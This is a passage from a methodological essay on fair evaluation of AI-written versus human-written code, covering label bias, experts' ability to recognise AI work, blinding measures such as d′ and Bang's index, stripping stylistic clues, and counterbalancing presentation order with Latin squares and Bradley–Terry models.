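Most of the researchers who ran the experiment worked for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and participants emailed their results to the study's coordinator. The engineers may therefore have hesitated to mark a colleague down for using AI, whatever they thought privately. They did mark junior colleagues down, but they faced no similar pressure to be kind to juniors. A replication by outside researchers with anonymous answers would help test this.

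The procedure may also matter. Engineers at the Chinese company each judged one author and never saw the other label. At Microsoft, everyone saw two authors who had used AI and two who hadn't, so an attentive participant could work out what the study was about and take care to treat both groups equally. Seeing both labels could also have the opposite effect, by drawing attention to a difference that participants would otherwise have ignored.

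Familiarity has the most support of these explanations because it fits both the pattern within one experiment and the difference between the two experiments. No study has directly tested the others. A single experiment could test several of these explanations by recruiting engineers from both companies, giving half of them one author and half four, and making the label prominent for some and inconspicuous for others.

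### Evidence from outside software

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less in all sorts of work, even when they were said to have used it only for proofreading. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann expect it to persist as AI spreads, while Butler and colleagues expect it to fade.

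The thirteen experiments measured trust in a person, so they agree with Gai and colleagues' result on competence but don't show whether an AI label changes judgements of the work itself. They also complicate the idea that reviewers prefer a human who takes responsibility, because participants trusted an AI that did a task alone more than a person who admitted using AI for the same task. Perhaps it was unclear which parts the person had done.

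Literature has a cleaner experiment than software does on how a label changes judgements of the same work. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style. One group saw no labels, a second saw the true labels, and a third saw them reversed.

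Without labels, people chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with true labels and rose to 61.5% with reversed labels. The 13.7 percentage point difference between the last two figures is the preference for whichever passage had the human label. The true labels turned a small majority for the AI into a small majority for Queneau. Labels could also reverse the result of a close comparison between two coding tools and a human developer.

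The experiment probably overstates the effect of the words "human" and "AI". The human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, while the AI label named GPT-4, so part of the preference may be respect for Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only with AI models as the judges. With the original wording, those models favoured the human label by 34.3 points, more than people did. An organiser who replaces human graders with an AI grader should therefore hide the source from it too.

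Unlike most exercises in literary style, a lipogram has a fixed standard, since it must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. People chose it in 12 of 31 cases when it was labelled as AI-written, and in only 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human-written. The numbers are small, but there was no sign that a human label helped a passage that had visibly failed. Whether code handles an empty list is similarly clear-cut, while its elegance is more a matter of taste, like style in the other exercises. Label effects should therefore be larger for judgements of readability and design than for judgements of correctness. That would weaken the case against blind evaluation, because readability and design are the main qualities that experts can judge and tests can't.

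### What an effect in the AI's favour would look like

Most of these experiments were designed to detect a penalty for the AI label. Bertram and colleagues instead found that participants rated the overall quality of the same code higher under that label. They suggest that their participants' youth may partly explain this, and cite earlier research in which student programmers also trusted automatic repairs more than human ones.

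An experiment that uses only an AI label and a human label can't show which label changed the scores. If the same code scores 7 under the AI label and 6 under the human label, reviewers may be generous to AI or harsh towards people. A third group that sees no label would help to separate these possibilities, as it did in the literary experiment, but not completely, because reviewers without a label may assume a source anyway.

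Higher ratings are also harmless if the code is good. The danger is that reviewers will trust an AI too much and accept faulty patches, which researchers can detect only if they know in advance which patches are faulty. Suppose half of the patches in an experiment are sound and half contain a serious bug. With invented numbers, the acceptance rates might be:

| Label and its effect | Sound patches | Faulty patches | All patches |
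|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| AI label, if reviewers trust AI more | 88% | 42% | 65% |
| AI label, if reviewers trust AI less | 70% | 18% | 44% |
| AI label, if it helps them find bugs | 80% | 12% | 46% |

The right-hand column is nearly the same in the last two rows, so researchers who recorded only the overall acceptance rate could mistake better reviewing for prejudice.

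Some evidence supports the last row. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired AI-generated code. Those who knew the code was AI-generated put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. However, the students did not have to decide whether to accept the code.

Reviewers may also differ so much in their trust in AI that the label's effects cancel out. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 12 of the 32 practitioners said they used different criteria for code with an AI label. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for style problems, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, said that AI code got little attention unless there was time to spare.

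Four reviews per engineer, as at Microsoft, are too few to measure the label's effect on each person. Researchers can instead ask about attitudes to AI before the experiment and compare the label's effect between groups with different attitudes. Gai and colleagues similarly separated engineers who used the AI assistant from those who didn't. The users' competence ratings were almost the same under both labels, whereas a bias towards AI would have led them to rate the assistant's other users as more competent.

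## Whether experts can tell which artifact an AI made

Hiding the source label prevents knowledge of the source from biasing a verdict only if the evaluators don't work out the source. METR and Patwardhan et al. both acknowledge that their evaluators may have worked it out.

METR gives two reasons why maintainers might be able to tell which patches an AI wrote. AI-written code often contains particular mistakes or has a particular style, and maintainers may remember the human patches because their projects had already merged them. The maintainers also saw the same problem several times, each time with a patch from a different model, so anyone who remembered the project's own fix could conclude that the other patches probably came from an AI.

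Recognising the human patches would also distort METR's adjustment, which divides AI acceptance rates by the 68% rate for human patches. If the maintainers would have accepted only 60% of the human patches without recognising them, a model with a 34% acceptance rate should have scored 57% after adjustment, not 50%. But they rejected about a third of the human patches, which would be unlikely if they had remembered merging most of them. METR asked for their reasons, their confidence and the time each review took, but the questions it lists do not ask them to guess the source, so nobody knows how often they recognised it.

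In GDPval, the clues pointed to particular companies. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who noticed these clues could favour one company's model over another's, as well as human work over AI work. Researchers running such a study should therefore ask graders to guess which model made each deliverable, not only whether an AI made it.

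### How well people do

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, tested whether software developers could tell ChatGPT's code from human code. They collected functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from public projects and had ChatGPT write its own version of each from the description. Developers with three to five years' experience then looked at ten human functions and ten by ChatGPT, with the comments removed, and said which were which. Twenty-one developers answered for Python and 23 for Java.

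Participants correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote a function 50% of the time for Python and 49.75% for Java, which is no better than chance. They mistook 59% of the AI functions for human work and 42% of the human functions for AI work, so they leaned towards answering "human" for both kinds.

In the full collection of Python code, ChatGPT's functions averaged 8 lines and the human ones 14, and ChatGPT's had longer names. One developer mentioned long variable names as a clue. But these average differences don't help much in judging a single function, because plenty of people write short functions with long names. Detection programs trained on the same collection did much better than the developers, with the best reaching 99% accuracy for Python and 97% for Java. The programs' input included the code comments, which the developers could not see.

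This survey dates from April 2023. Models write code differently now, and developers have read far more AI-generated code, so the result could have changed in either direction.

Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test in *BEAGLE*, in which 71 people tried to tell real students' programming sessions from simulated ones. Their accuracy was 52.8%, statistically equivalent to chance. But the researchers had built the simulator to imitate struggling beginners. An agent meant to write good code may be much easier to spot.

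An older study found the opposite. Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024), in *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, collected 100 submissions for a physics coding course at Durham University: 50 by students, 40 by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 10 that mixed student and GPT-4 work. Three markers graded everything blind and then guessed the source. They were right 85.3% of the time on average, with individual scores of 89%, 77% and 90%. However, they judged plots drawn by the code, not the code itself. The researchers also could not rule out that some students had used AI against the rules.

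Specialists in other fields often find it hard to tell AI work from human work. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In two much smaller studies, instructors were close to chance with machine-generated questions, and experienced reviewers had difficulty with research abstracts about shoulder and elbow surgery.

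None of these tests gave maintainers whole patches by current coding agents, so how well maintainers would identify such patches is unknown. They would probably do better than the developers in 2023, because a patch contains more clues than a single function and maintainers know how their project's contributors usually write.

### Measuring recognition

The percentage of correct guesses can be misleading. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones. If they had called 90% of each kind AI-made, they would have been right 79% of the time without being able to tell the two apart.

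A better measure needs two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of AI artifacts that evaluators call AI-made, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of human artifacts that they call AI-made. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), compares them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If evaluators label AI work and human work as AI-made at the same rate, d′ is 0, however suspicious they are.

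Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDEFORGE*, used this measure for presentation slides. Eight people looked at one slide at a time and classified it as human-made or AI-generated. Some slides were human originals and the rest were reconstructions by AI systems. Nobody saw two versions of the same slide, which kept them from comparing a copy with its original. They judged 77.4% of the slides by Claude Code to be AI-generated, along with 23.6% of the human originals:

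d′ = z(0.774) − z(0.236) ≈ 0.75 − (−0.72) = 1.47

With equal numbers of each kind, this corresponds to being right about 77% of the time. The developers in the 2023 survey had a d′ of about −0.01.

Participants judged 10.7% of the slides from the researchers' own system to be AI-generated, a smaller share than for the human originals (d′ = −0.52). But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the system is designed to preserve the content and layout of existing slides, so it had human work to build on.

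Sensitivity also depends on how much material people see. If one plot gives a d′ of 0.4, enough to be right 58% of the time, then 14 plots with independent clues give 0.4 × √14 ≈ 1.5, enough to be right 77% of the time. Clues from the same author overlap, so the real increase would be smaller. The amount of material may still help explain why markers who saw 14 plots per submission did so much better than developers who saw a few lines of code.

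#### Bang's blinding index

Clinical trials often use a simpler measure, Bang's blinding index, which allows for people who answer "don't know". It is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers. It runs from −1, when everyone is wrong, to 1, when everyone is right. If maintainers give 50 answers about AI patches, with 30 right, 10 wrong and 10 "don't know", the index is (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.4.

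Organisers should calculate the index separately for each source. In the 2023 survey, it was about −0.18 for the AI functions and +0.17 for the human ones. Someone who saw only the second figure might think the developers could recognise human code, but they had just called most of the functions human. For the slides, the index was 0.55 for those by Claude Code and 0.53 for the human originals, which shows that the evaluators could recognise both.

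#### Errors in the key

Both measures assume that the organisers know who made each artifact. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined AIDev, a widely used collection of changes to GitHub projects, and removed 1,044 changes from its human-written sample because automated agents had made them.

Such mistakes make evaluators look worse than they are. Suppose they call 80% of AI patches and 20% of human patches AI-made, but a tenth of the patches labelled human came from an AI. The measured false-alarm rate will be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% instead of 20%, because correct guesses about the mislabelled patches count as false alarms. Organisers can avoid this by using human code from before AI coding tools existed, but a project's maintainers are then more likely to have seen it before.

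### How much bias gets through

Recognition does no harm to a verdict unless the evaluator also treats AI work differently. Suppose that maintainers take 0.3 standard deviations off the score of any patch they believe an AI made. If they believe this of 60% of the AI patches, the average AI score falls by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If they also believe it of 40% of the human patches, the average human score falls by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The gap between the two has grown by 0.06, although the organisers hid every label. In general:

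bias = label effect × (share of AI artifacts believed to be AI-made − share of human artifacts believed to be AI-made)

When the labels are visible and true, the shares are 100% and 0%, so the bias equals the whole label effect. If the evaluators can't tell the sources apart, the shares are equal and the bias is zero. The table applies the formula to the tests above, with the same invented label effect of 0.3 throughout.

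| Test | AI work judged AI-made | Human work judged AI-made | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, functions by ChatGPT | 41.1% | 41.6% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Lecturers, academic texts | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Eight participants, slides by Claude Code | 77.4% | 23.6% | 1.47 | 0.16 |

Even in the last row, blinding removes almost half of the label effect. The experiments with software engineers found no clear label effect on ratings of the code itself, so there may be little bias even when experts recognize the AI's work. This is less certain for pairwise comparisons, which may also make recognition easier. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people identified AI texts more accurately when they saw them next to human ones.

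The formula can also correct a result. In the invented example from the beginning, the gap between human and AI acceptance rates was 15 percentage points with labels and 5 when a second group judged the patches without them, so the label seemed to account for 10 points. But if the second group believed that 60% of the AI patches and 40% of the human ones were AI-made, a fifth of the label effect remained in their verdicts. The 10-point drop is then four fifths of the label effect, so the full effect is 12.5 points and the gap without it is 15 − 12.5 = 2.5 points.

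If the second group had guessed 16 of the 20 patches correctly, with shares of 80% and 20%, blinding would have removed only 40% of the label effect. The full effect would then be 25 points, and the AI patches would be ahead by 10 points. An organiser who skipped the guess test would have wrongly reported that they were behind.

These corrections assume that a suspicion affects a verdict as much as a label does. A maintainer who is only 60% sure that an AI wrote a patch will probably react less strongly than one who has been told so, which would make the correction too large.

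The formula can also understate the bias if the people who dislike AI code are the best at spotting it. Suppose half of the maintainers penalise it by 0.6 and have shares of 80% and 20%, while the other half apply no penalty and have shares of 50% and 50%. Applying the formula to the average penalty of 0.3 and the average shares of 65% and 35% gives a bias of 0.09. But the bias is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the first half and zero for the second, so the true average is 0.18. Organisers with enough data should therefore calculate the bias for each group, or each maintainer, and average the results.

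### When the guess comes from the quality

An evaluator can guess correctly without recognising anything about the source. People who expect AI work to be bad will guess "AI" when the work is bad, and they will often be right if the AI's work is worse.

This probably happened at Durham. The markers gave each guess on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 ("definitely AI") to 3 ("definitely human"):

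| Submissions | Average mark | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.9% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 with an improved prompt | 48.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 71.9% | 0.47 |
| Students and GPT-4 mixed | 76.0% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4 with an improved prompt | 81.1% | 1.17 |
| Students | 91.9% | 2.37 |

The markers judged better work to be more human, with only one pair out of order, and Yeadon and colleagues noticed the same tendency. The markers may also have recognised something about GPT-3.5's style, but they could have done nearly as well by calling every weak submission AI-made. If they did that, their accuracy would fall as the models improved, even if the models' style stayed as distinctive.

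A guess test then wrongly suggests that the blind failed. Suppose 6 of the 10 AI patches and 3 of the 10 human ones are poor, and the maintainers judge them all fairly. Asked for the source, they call each poor patch AI-made and each good one human-made, and are right about 13 of the 20. They have called 60% of the AI patches and 30% of the human ones AI-made. An organiser who knows from another experiment that the label effect is 10 points would multiply it by the difference between those shares and subtract 3 points of supposed bias from the 30-point gap in quality, although the whole gap was real.

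The mistake can also go the other way. If the AI patches are better than the human ones but maintainers expect AI work to be worse, they may guess that 30% of the AI patches and 60% of the human patches are AI-made. If these suspicions affect their scores, they will penalise the human patches more often and the AI's lead will look too large, even though their worse-than-chance guesses make the blinding look excellent.

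Organisers can check whether experts are guessing from quality alone by comparing guesses about patches that other maintainers scored as equal in quality. In the first example, the maintainers call all nine poor patches AI-made, including the three by humans, and all eleven good patches human-made. They can't tell the sources apart within either group, so their guesses reflect only quality. Organisers can also ask for the reason behind each guess. A maintainer who answers "It named the variable three different ways" is judging quality, but one who answers "there was a leftover line addressed to the user" has found a clue to the source.

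An expert's suspicion that an AI made an artifact can be hard to separate from their judgment of its quality. A maintainer may find one clumsy line in a patch, suspect an AI wrote it, and read the rest more harshly. The patch's quality then contributes to the suspicion, which in turn affects the verdict.

If maintainers infer the source from quality, the AI patches they take for human work will be the best of the AI patches. An organiser who counts only those, to leave out the patches maintainers recognised as AI work, will make the AI look better than it is.

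### When to ask

If maintainers are asked to guess whether AI wrote a patch before they give their verdict, they will be thinking about AI while they judge it. Asking after each verdict is little better, since they will all be looking for signs of AI from the second patch onwards.

The organisers therefore usually ask after all the verdicts are in. By then the maintainers may have forgotten the early patches, so the organisers have to show those patches again. The maintainers will also have seen all twenty patches and may notice that ten share a style, which they could not have known when they judged the first one. Their answers may therefore overstate how much they recognised while judging.

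With enough maintainers, the organisers can avoid this by asking some of them, chosen at random, to guess the source of their first patch right after they review it. Each of these maintainers provides only one guess, and their later verdicts no longer count as blind. With 40 guesses, the percentage correct has a standard error of about 8 points, so this method can detect strong recognition but not a slight ability to tell the sources apart.

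Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who recover tend to guess that they got the drug. One solution is to ask patients for their guess early, before the treatment has had time to work. For software, researchers could show each patch to a separate group for perhaps thirty seconds, which is long enough to notice the style but too short to judge whether the code is correct. This group would be looking for clues, which the actual evaluators might not do, so its success rate is more of an upper limit on theirs.

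There is also evidence that revealing the sources too early would undermine blinding. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. One group was told after each pair whether they had been right, and their accuracy improved significantly. Each participant saw only about 20 pairs, so evaluators in an ordinary software study could learn just as quickly if the sources leaked.

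Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they rated their confidence highest, partly because they had started with wrong ideas about how AI texts read. A maintainer's certainty that an AI wrote a patch is therefore poor evidence that the blinding failed. That certainty may still affect the verdict, since people are more likely to act on a belief they are sure of, even if it is wrong.

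### Removing the clues

If evaluators recognise AI work, the organisers can try to make the artifacts look more alike. Some clues are easy to remove because they have nothing to do with quality. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect AI-written code, found that AI samples often began with a stray line containing only the name of the programming language. Organisers can delete such lines, and Grok's references to itself, without making the work worse. OpenAI could likewise have replaced the em dashes in GDPval.

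Other clues are in the text that accompanies the code. The classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) identified which of five coding agents had submitted a change. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false ones, was 97.2% on a set of 33,580 changes. OpenAI's Codex stood out for multi-line commit messages (the notes saved with each change), and GitHub Copilot for detailed descriptions. Claude Code was recognisable more from the code itself, including its comments and conditional statements. The classifier distinguished agents from one another rather than from people, but these clues give organisers a list of what to check.

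Researchers could replace every message and description with a neutral one-line summary. This loses little if the study is about code. If the study is about contributions as maintainers receive them, it hides a real difference, because a clear explanation is part of what makes a contribution good.

#### Formatting

An automatic formatter gives all code the same spacing, indentation and line breaks without changing what it does. Many projects already require one, so running it on every patch rarely removes anything a maintainer would value.

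The layout of code can reveal a lot about whether an AI wrote it. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob (2026) trained a detector on simple measures of style and structure, using a collection of 600,000 human and AI samples. Given one random sample of each kind, it would rank the AI sample as more likely to be AI-made 99.5% of the time. A second detector, using a neural network's representation of the code, did so 99.4% of the time. Formatting would remove some of the clues these programs use but leave names, comments and the structure of the code unchanged. People may also miss clues that a program can detect, as the developers' survey showed, so organisers should run a small test of how well experts guess the source before and after formatting.

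#### Comments

Xu and colleagues removed all comments from their functions because they thought the comments might influence the guesses. That was sensible in a test of recognition. Removing comments would do much more harm in an evaluation of quality, because comments help people understand code, as they seem to have done in the 2012 experiment on patch maintainability.

Organisers can compare how much removing comments would shift the scores with how much bias it would prevent. Suppose that good comments raise the average score of the AI patches by 0.15 standard deviations and that of the human patches by 0.05. Removing all comments then shifts the comparison by 0.10 against the AI. If the bias from recognition was only 0.06, removing the comments distorts the comparison more than leaving them in.

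#### Style

The most thorough way to hide which patches an AI wrote is to have an AI model rewrite them all in one style, but the rewriter might fix some faults and introduce others. It also can't hide differences in simplicity without changing something a maintainer ought to judge. ChatGPT's Python functions, for example, had fewer lines and fewer possible paths through the code than the human ones. That simplicity is a clue to the source, whether it is a strength or a sign that the functions left out details the human code handled.

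The organisers could instead ask the model to write like a person from the start. *code_transformed* (2025) found that models imitated human style well when given a human solution to the same problem, but diverged from that style without one. Providing a human solution in an evaluation is close to cheating, because the model is no longer solving the problem alone.

Asking an AI for worse code doesn't reliably hide its source either. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) had AI models judge whether answers to two programming exercises came from students or from an AI. One prompt asked the AI for beginners' mistakes and poor style. On the first exercise, this seems to have made the AI easier to detect. An AI answer looked more artificial than a student's about 82% of the time, up from 74% with the ordinary prompt. On the second exercise, the figure fell from 85% to 76%.

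Wang and colleagues built a system that uses a model to simulate beginning programmers. On one exercise, the model solved the problem every time when given an ordinary prompt, but the system solved it in only 10% of attempts and kept repeating its errors, as beginners do. This was the project's aim, but disguising a model's code this way would ruin an evaluation of how well the model can program.

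A fairer way to reduce differences in style is to give every contributor the same rules in advance, such as the project's conventions for names and comments. The maintainers can then still judge how well the AI and the human developers apply those rules. This isn't possible with human patches that already exist. The results also apply only to models that receive such instructions, though a developer who uses an agent on a real project would usually provide them.

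## Whether presentation order changes the verdict, and how counterbalancing deals with it

Even when blinding works, maintainers can favour one source if its patches tend to come first. Organisers can control the order, though not what maintainers guess about a patch's source.

### Position, sequence and carryover

When maintainers compare two patches, they may read the one on the left or at the top more carefully, or pick it when they see no difference.

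A maintainer who judges twenty patches one at a time also changes along the way. Practice may help the maintainer find more bugs in later patches, while tiredness makes bugs easier to miss. Standards can shift too, for example when a run of mediocre patches lowers expectations. These changes can have opposite effects, so the maintainer may read the tenth patch most strictly.

Carryover depends on which artifact came before, not just on how many. A maintainer who has just read a patch that handles an empty list will notice if the next patch for the same bug doesn't. The second verdict may be better informed, so carryover isn't always a mistake, but the maintainer has not examined the two patches in the same way.

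Counterbalancing can spread the effects of tiredness evenly across the patches, because tiredness affects whichever patch comes last. But carryover depends on the patches themselves, so it may stay uneven whatever order the organisers use.

### How large the effects are

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured effect of presentation order in comparisons of code. The study used an add-on for a popular code editor, also called Copilot Arena, that showed developers two AI-written completions of their code, one above the other. Developers pressed Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and each acceptance counted as a vote. The researchers randomised which of ten AI models appeared on top, so the top completions were no better on average. Yet across 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, the top completion was chosen 86% of the time.

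Tab, the easier keystroke, selects the top completion, and Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing it by reflex. Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, which the researchers take as a sign that the choice was not automatic. But a developer could spend six seconds reading the top completion, find it good enough and never look at the other. The timing data fit this explanation, because people who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were comparing them, while people who chose the top one did not.

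The votes probably still contain some information about the code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used votes from Copilot Arena and checked 30 of the completion choices against other people's judgements. The majority agreed with the original user in 25 cases, though people who shared the habit of choosing the top completion would also agree with one another. The researchers also tested AI judges, but not developers, for position bias by swapping the order of each pair, and found strong bias in most of the AI judges.

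The 86% figure is a poor guide to how maintainers would compare whole patches, because they would spend minutes or hours on each pair, and a sensible organiser would make both answers equally easy to give.

#### Files within a patch

Experiments on code review give a better idea of what happens when people read for longer. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for a random part of the group.

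Of the 56 participants who had the first bug, an unhandled special case, in the first file, 34 (61%) found it. Of the 50 who had it in the last file, 18 (36%) did, which is a 64% drop in the odds of finding it. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run on into code meant for a different case. It was found by 52% of those who had it in the first file and 43% of those who had it in the last, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35).

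The order effect could be the same for both bugs. Being first multiplied the odds of detection by 2.75 for the special case and by 1.44 for the missing statement, but the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 0.7 to 3.1, which includes 2.75.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said afterwards that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. Organisers therefore can't rely on evaluators to report an order effect.

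*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real changes to 182 projects. Of the files that came first in a change, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth place. The difference is small, and order may not be the cause. Only large changes have a thirtieth file, and GitHub lists files alphabetically, so later files may differ in kind from earlier ones.

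In their analysis of review comments, each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If AI patches typically touch ten files and human patches three, the odds for each file in an AI patch would be 0.913⁷ ≈ 0.53 times those for a file in a human patch. Reviewers might therefore miss more faults in the AI patches simply because those patches are longer. Reordering the patches can't correct this, because the effect depends on the number of files within each patch.

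### Balancing the order

Suppose two patches are equally good, but maintainers choose whichever comes first 60% of the time. If the AI patch comes first in 70% of the pairs, it will appear to win

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

of them. More data won't help. With 2,000 pairs the standard error would be about 1.1 points, so a lead that comes entirely from the order would look like solid evidence. If each source comes first in half the pairs, the AI's share is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%, as it should be.

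With a bias as strong as Copilot Arena's, even a slight imbalance in presentation order would skew the results. An AI that came first in 55% of pairs would appear to win 53.6% of them.

The simplest remedy is to toss a coin for each pair. This is fair on average and works well with thousands of votes. In about 12% of studies with only 20 pairs, however, one source or the other will come first at least 14 times, the 70% imbalance in the example. Small studies should therefore fix the balance in advance and use chance only to decide who gets which order.

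#### Two sources

In the running example, ten maintainers could compare an AI patch with a human patch for each of ten tasks. The organisers randomly split the maintainers into two groups of five. The first group sees the AI patch on the left for tasks 1 to 5 and on the right for tasks 6 to 10, and the second group sees the reverse. Five maintainers then see each pair in one arrangement and five see it in the other. Each maintainer also sees the AI patch on both sides over the ten tasks, because keeping it on one side would make it easier to identify.

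Maintainers who rate one patch at a time can follow the same plan. Half of them see the AI patch before the human one (AB), and half see it after (BA). Researchers call this a crossover design because each person judges both sources and the two groups switch sources halfway through.

#### Four sources

Four sources have 24 possible orders, but a Latin square needs only four of them. A Latin square is a grid in which each letter appears once in every row and once in every column. Let A be a human, B a person using an AI, and C and D two coding agents:

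| Maintainer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The first row is A, B, D, C. From each row to the next, A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D, and D becomes A.

Each source now takes each place once. It also comes directly after each of the other three exactly once, which makes the square balanced for carryover. Many Latin squares lack this balance. The more obvious square, with the rows ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, puts B directly after A three times and never after C or D. If A's patches are excellent, B's would suffer from the comparison far more than C's or D's. Three sources need all six possible orders for the same balance.

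The number of maintainers should be a multiple of four, so twelve would suit this design better than ten. Organisers who also want to vary other factors, such as the source label or task difficulty, can use the algorithm by Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha, which constructs designs for factors with two to five levels.

The four patches that a maintainer reads should also be for four different tasks. If every maintainer gets the tasks in the same order, each task still appears once with each source, so the comparison between sources is fair. But if the verdicts on the fourth patch are the harshest, the organisers can't tell whether the maintainers were tired or the fourth task was hard. A second set of four maintainers could take the tasks in reverse order to separate the two effects.

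#### Waves

With many patches for the same tasks, the organisers also have to keep those patches apart. METR did this with its waves, none of which repeated a problem. For ten tasks with two patches each, the procedure could be:

1. Choose five tasks at random. Put their AI patches in wave 1 and their human patches in wave 2.
2. Do the opposite for the other five tasks, so that each wave contains five patches from each source.
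3. Shuffle the ten tasks and use the same task order in both waves. Nine other patches will then separate the two for any one task. If the organisers shuffled each wave separately, the last patch of wave 1 and the first of wave 2 might be for the same bug.
4. Give half of the maintainers wave 2 first.

This weakens the memory of the earlier patch but doesn't erase it. A maintainer may well recall how a bug was solved nine patches ago, particularly if the bug was unusual.

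### Estimating the order effect

Organisers who record the positions can measure the order effect as well as balance it. The usual tool for pairwise comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source *i* a strength πᵢ. The probability that *i* beats *j* is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), so a source twice as strong as another has a two-thirds chance of beating it.

Sports statisticians extended the model to allow for home advantage, and the same extension works for the patch that comes first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the version proposed by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. When *i* comes first, it beats *j* with probability

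γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

The order term γ is the factor by which coming first multiplies a source's odds of winning. If γ is 1, order makes no difference. If the first of two equally good patches wins 60% of the time, γ is 60 / 40 = 1.5. Many papers use logarithms instead, as *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does. The log-odds of winning are then the difference in strength plus an order term, which is zero when order has no effect.

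Suppose the AI patch wins 69 of 100 comparisons when it comes first and 50 of 100 when it comes second. Its odds are 69 / 31 = 2.23 in the first case and 1 in the second. If *r* is the AI's strength divided by the human's, the model sets these odds equal to γ*r* and *r*/γ. Multiplying the odds gives *r*² and dividing them gives γ². Both equal 2.23, so *r* and γ are each about 1.49. Without an order effect, the AI patch would win about 60% of the comparisons. If two patches were equally strong, the one shown first would also win about 60%.

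The simple average of 69% and 50% is 59.5%, so the model adds little to a balanced design here, but it matters more when the order effect is strong. Chi and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model without an order term. The best and worst of the models they compared differed by 0.22 in log-odds, which means the best would win about 55.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. An order effect of 86% pulls such win rates towards 50%, because most votes go to the top completion whichever model wrote it. By a rough calculation, an order term would raise the 55.5% to about 61%. The ranking would hardly change, because they randomised the positions.

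Even the 61% depends on how the bias works. The order term assumes that every user leans towards the top completion to the same degree. If instead 72% of votes went to the top completion regardless of its content and the other 28% reflected a real choice, the top completion would still get 86% of the votes, but the better model would have won about 70% of the real choices.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found the same compression when AI models chose between human and AI texts. Across 27 runs, the models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, position alone decided 40% of the items. The study showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first text would score 50%. A result near 50% in a balanced study can therefore mean that the two sources are equally good, or that the evaluators were barely comparing them. Reporting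 the order term shows which is more likely.

The order term combines everything that helps the first patch, including closer reading, an easier keystroke and making the second patch look worse by comparison. Using it also means assuming that coming first helps every source equally. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, proposed a model for chess in which the advantage of moving first can be larger between strong players. Something similar could happen with code, since a maintainer who finds both patches excellent might let the order decide, while one who finds both poor might look for the less harmful one.

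With only two sources, the organisers can't check this assumption. They have two win rates and two unknowns, so the model always fits perfectly. Four sources give 12 ordered pairs, enough to estimate a separate order effect for each source.

### Carryover that differs by direction

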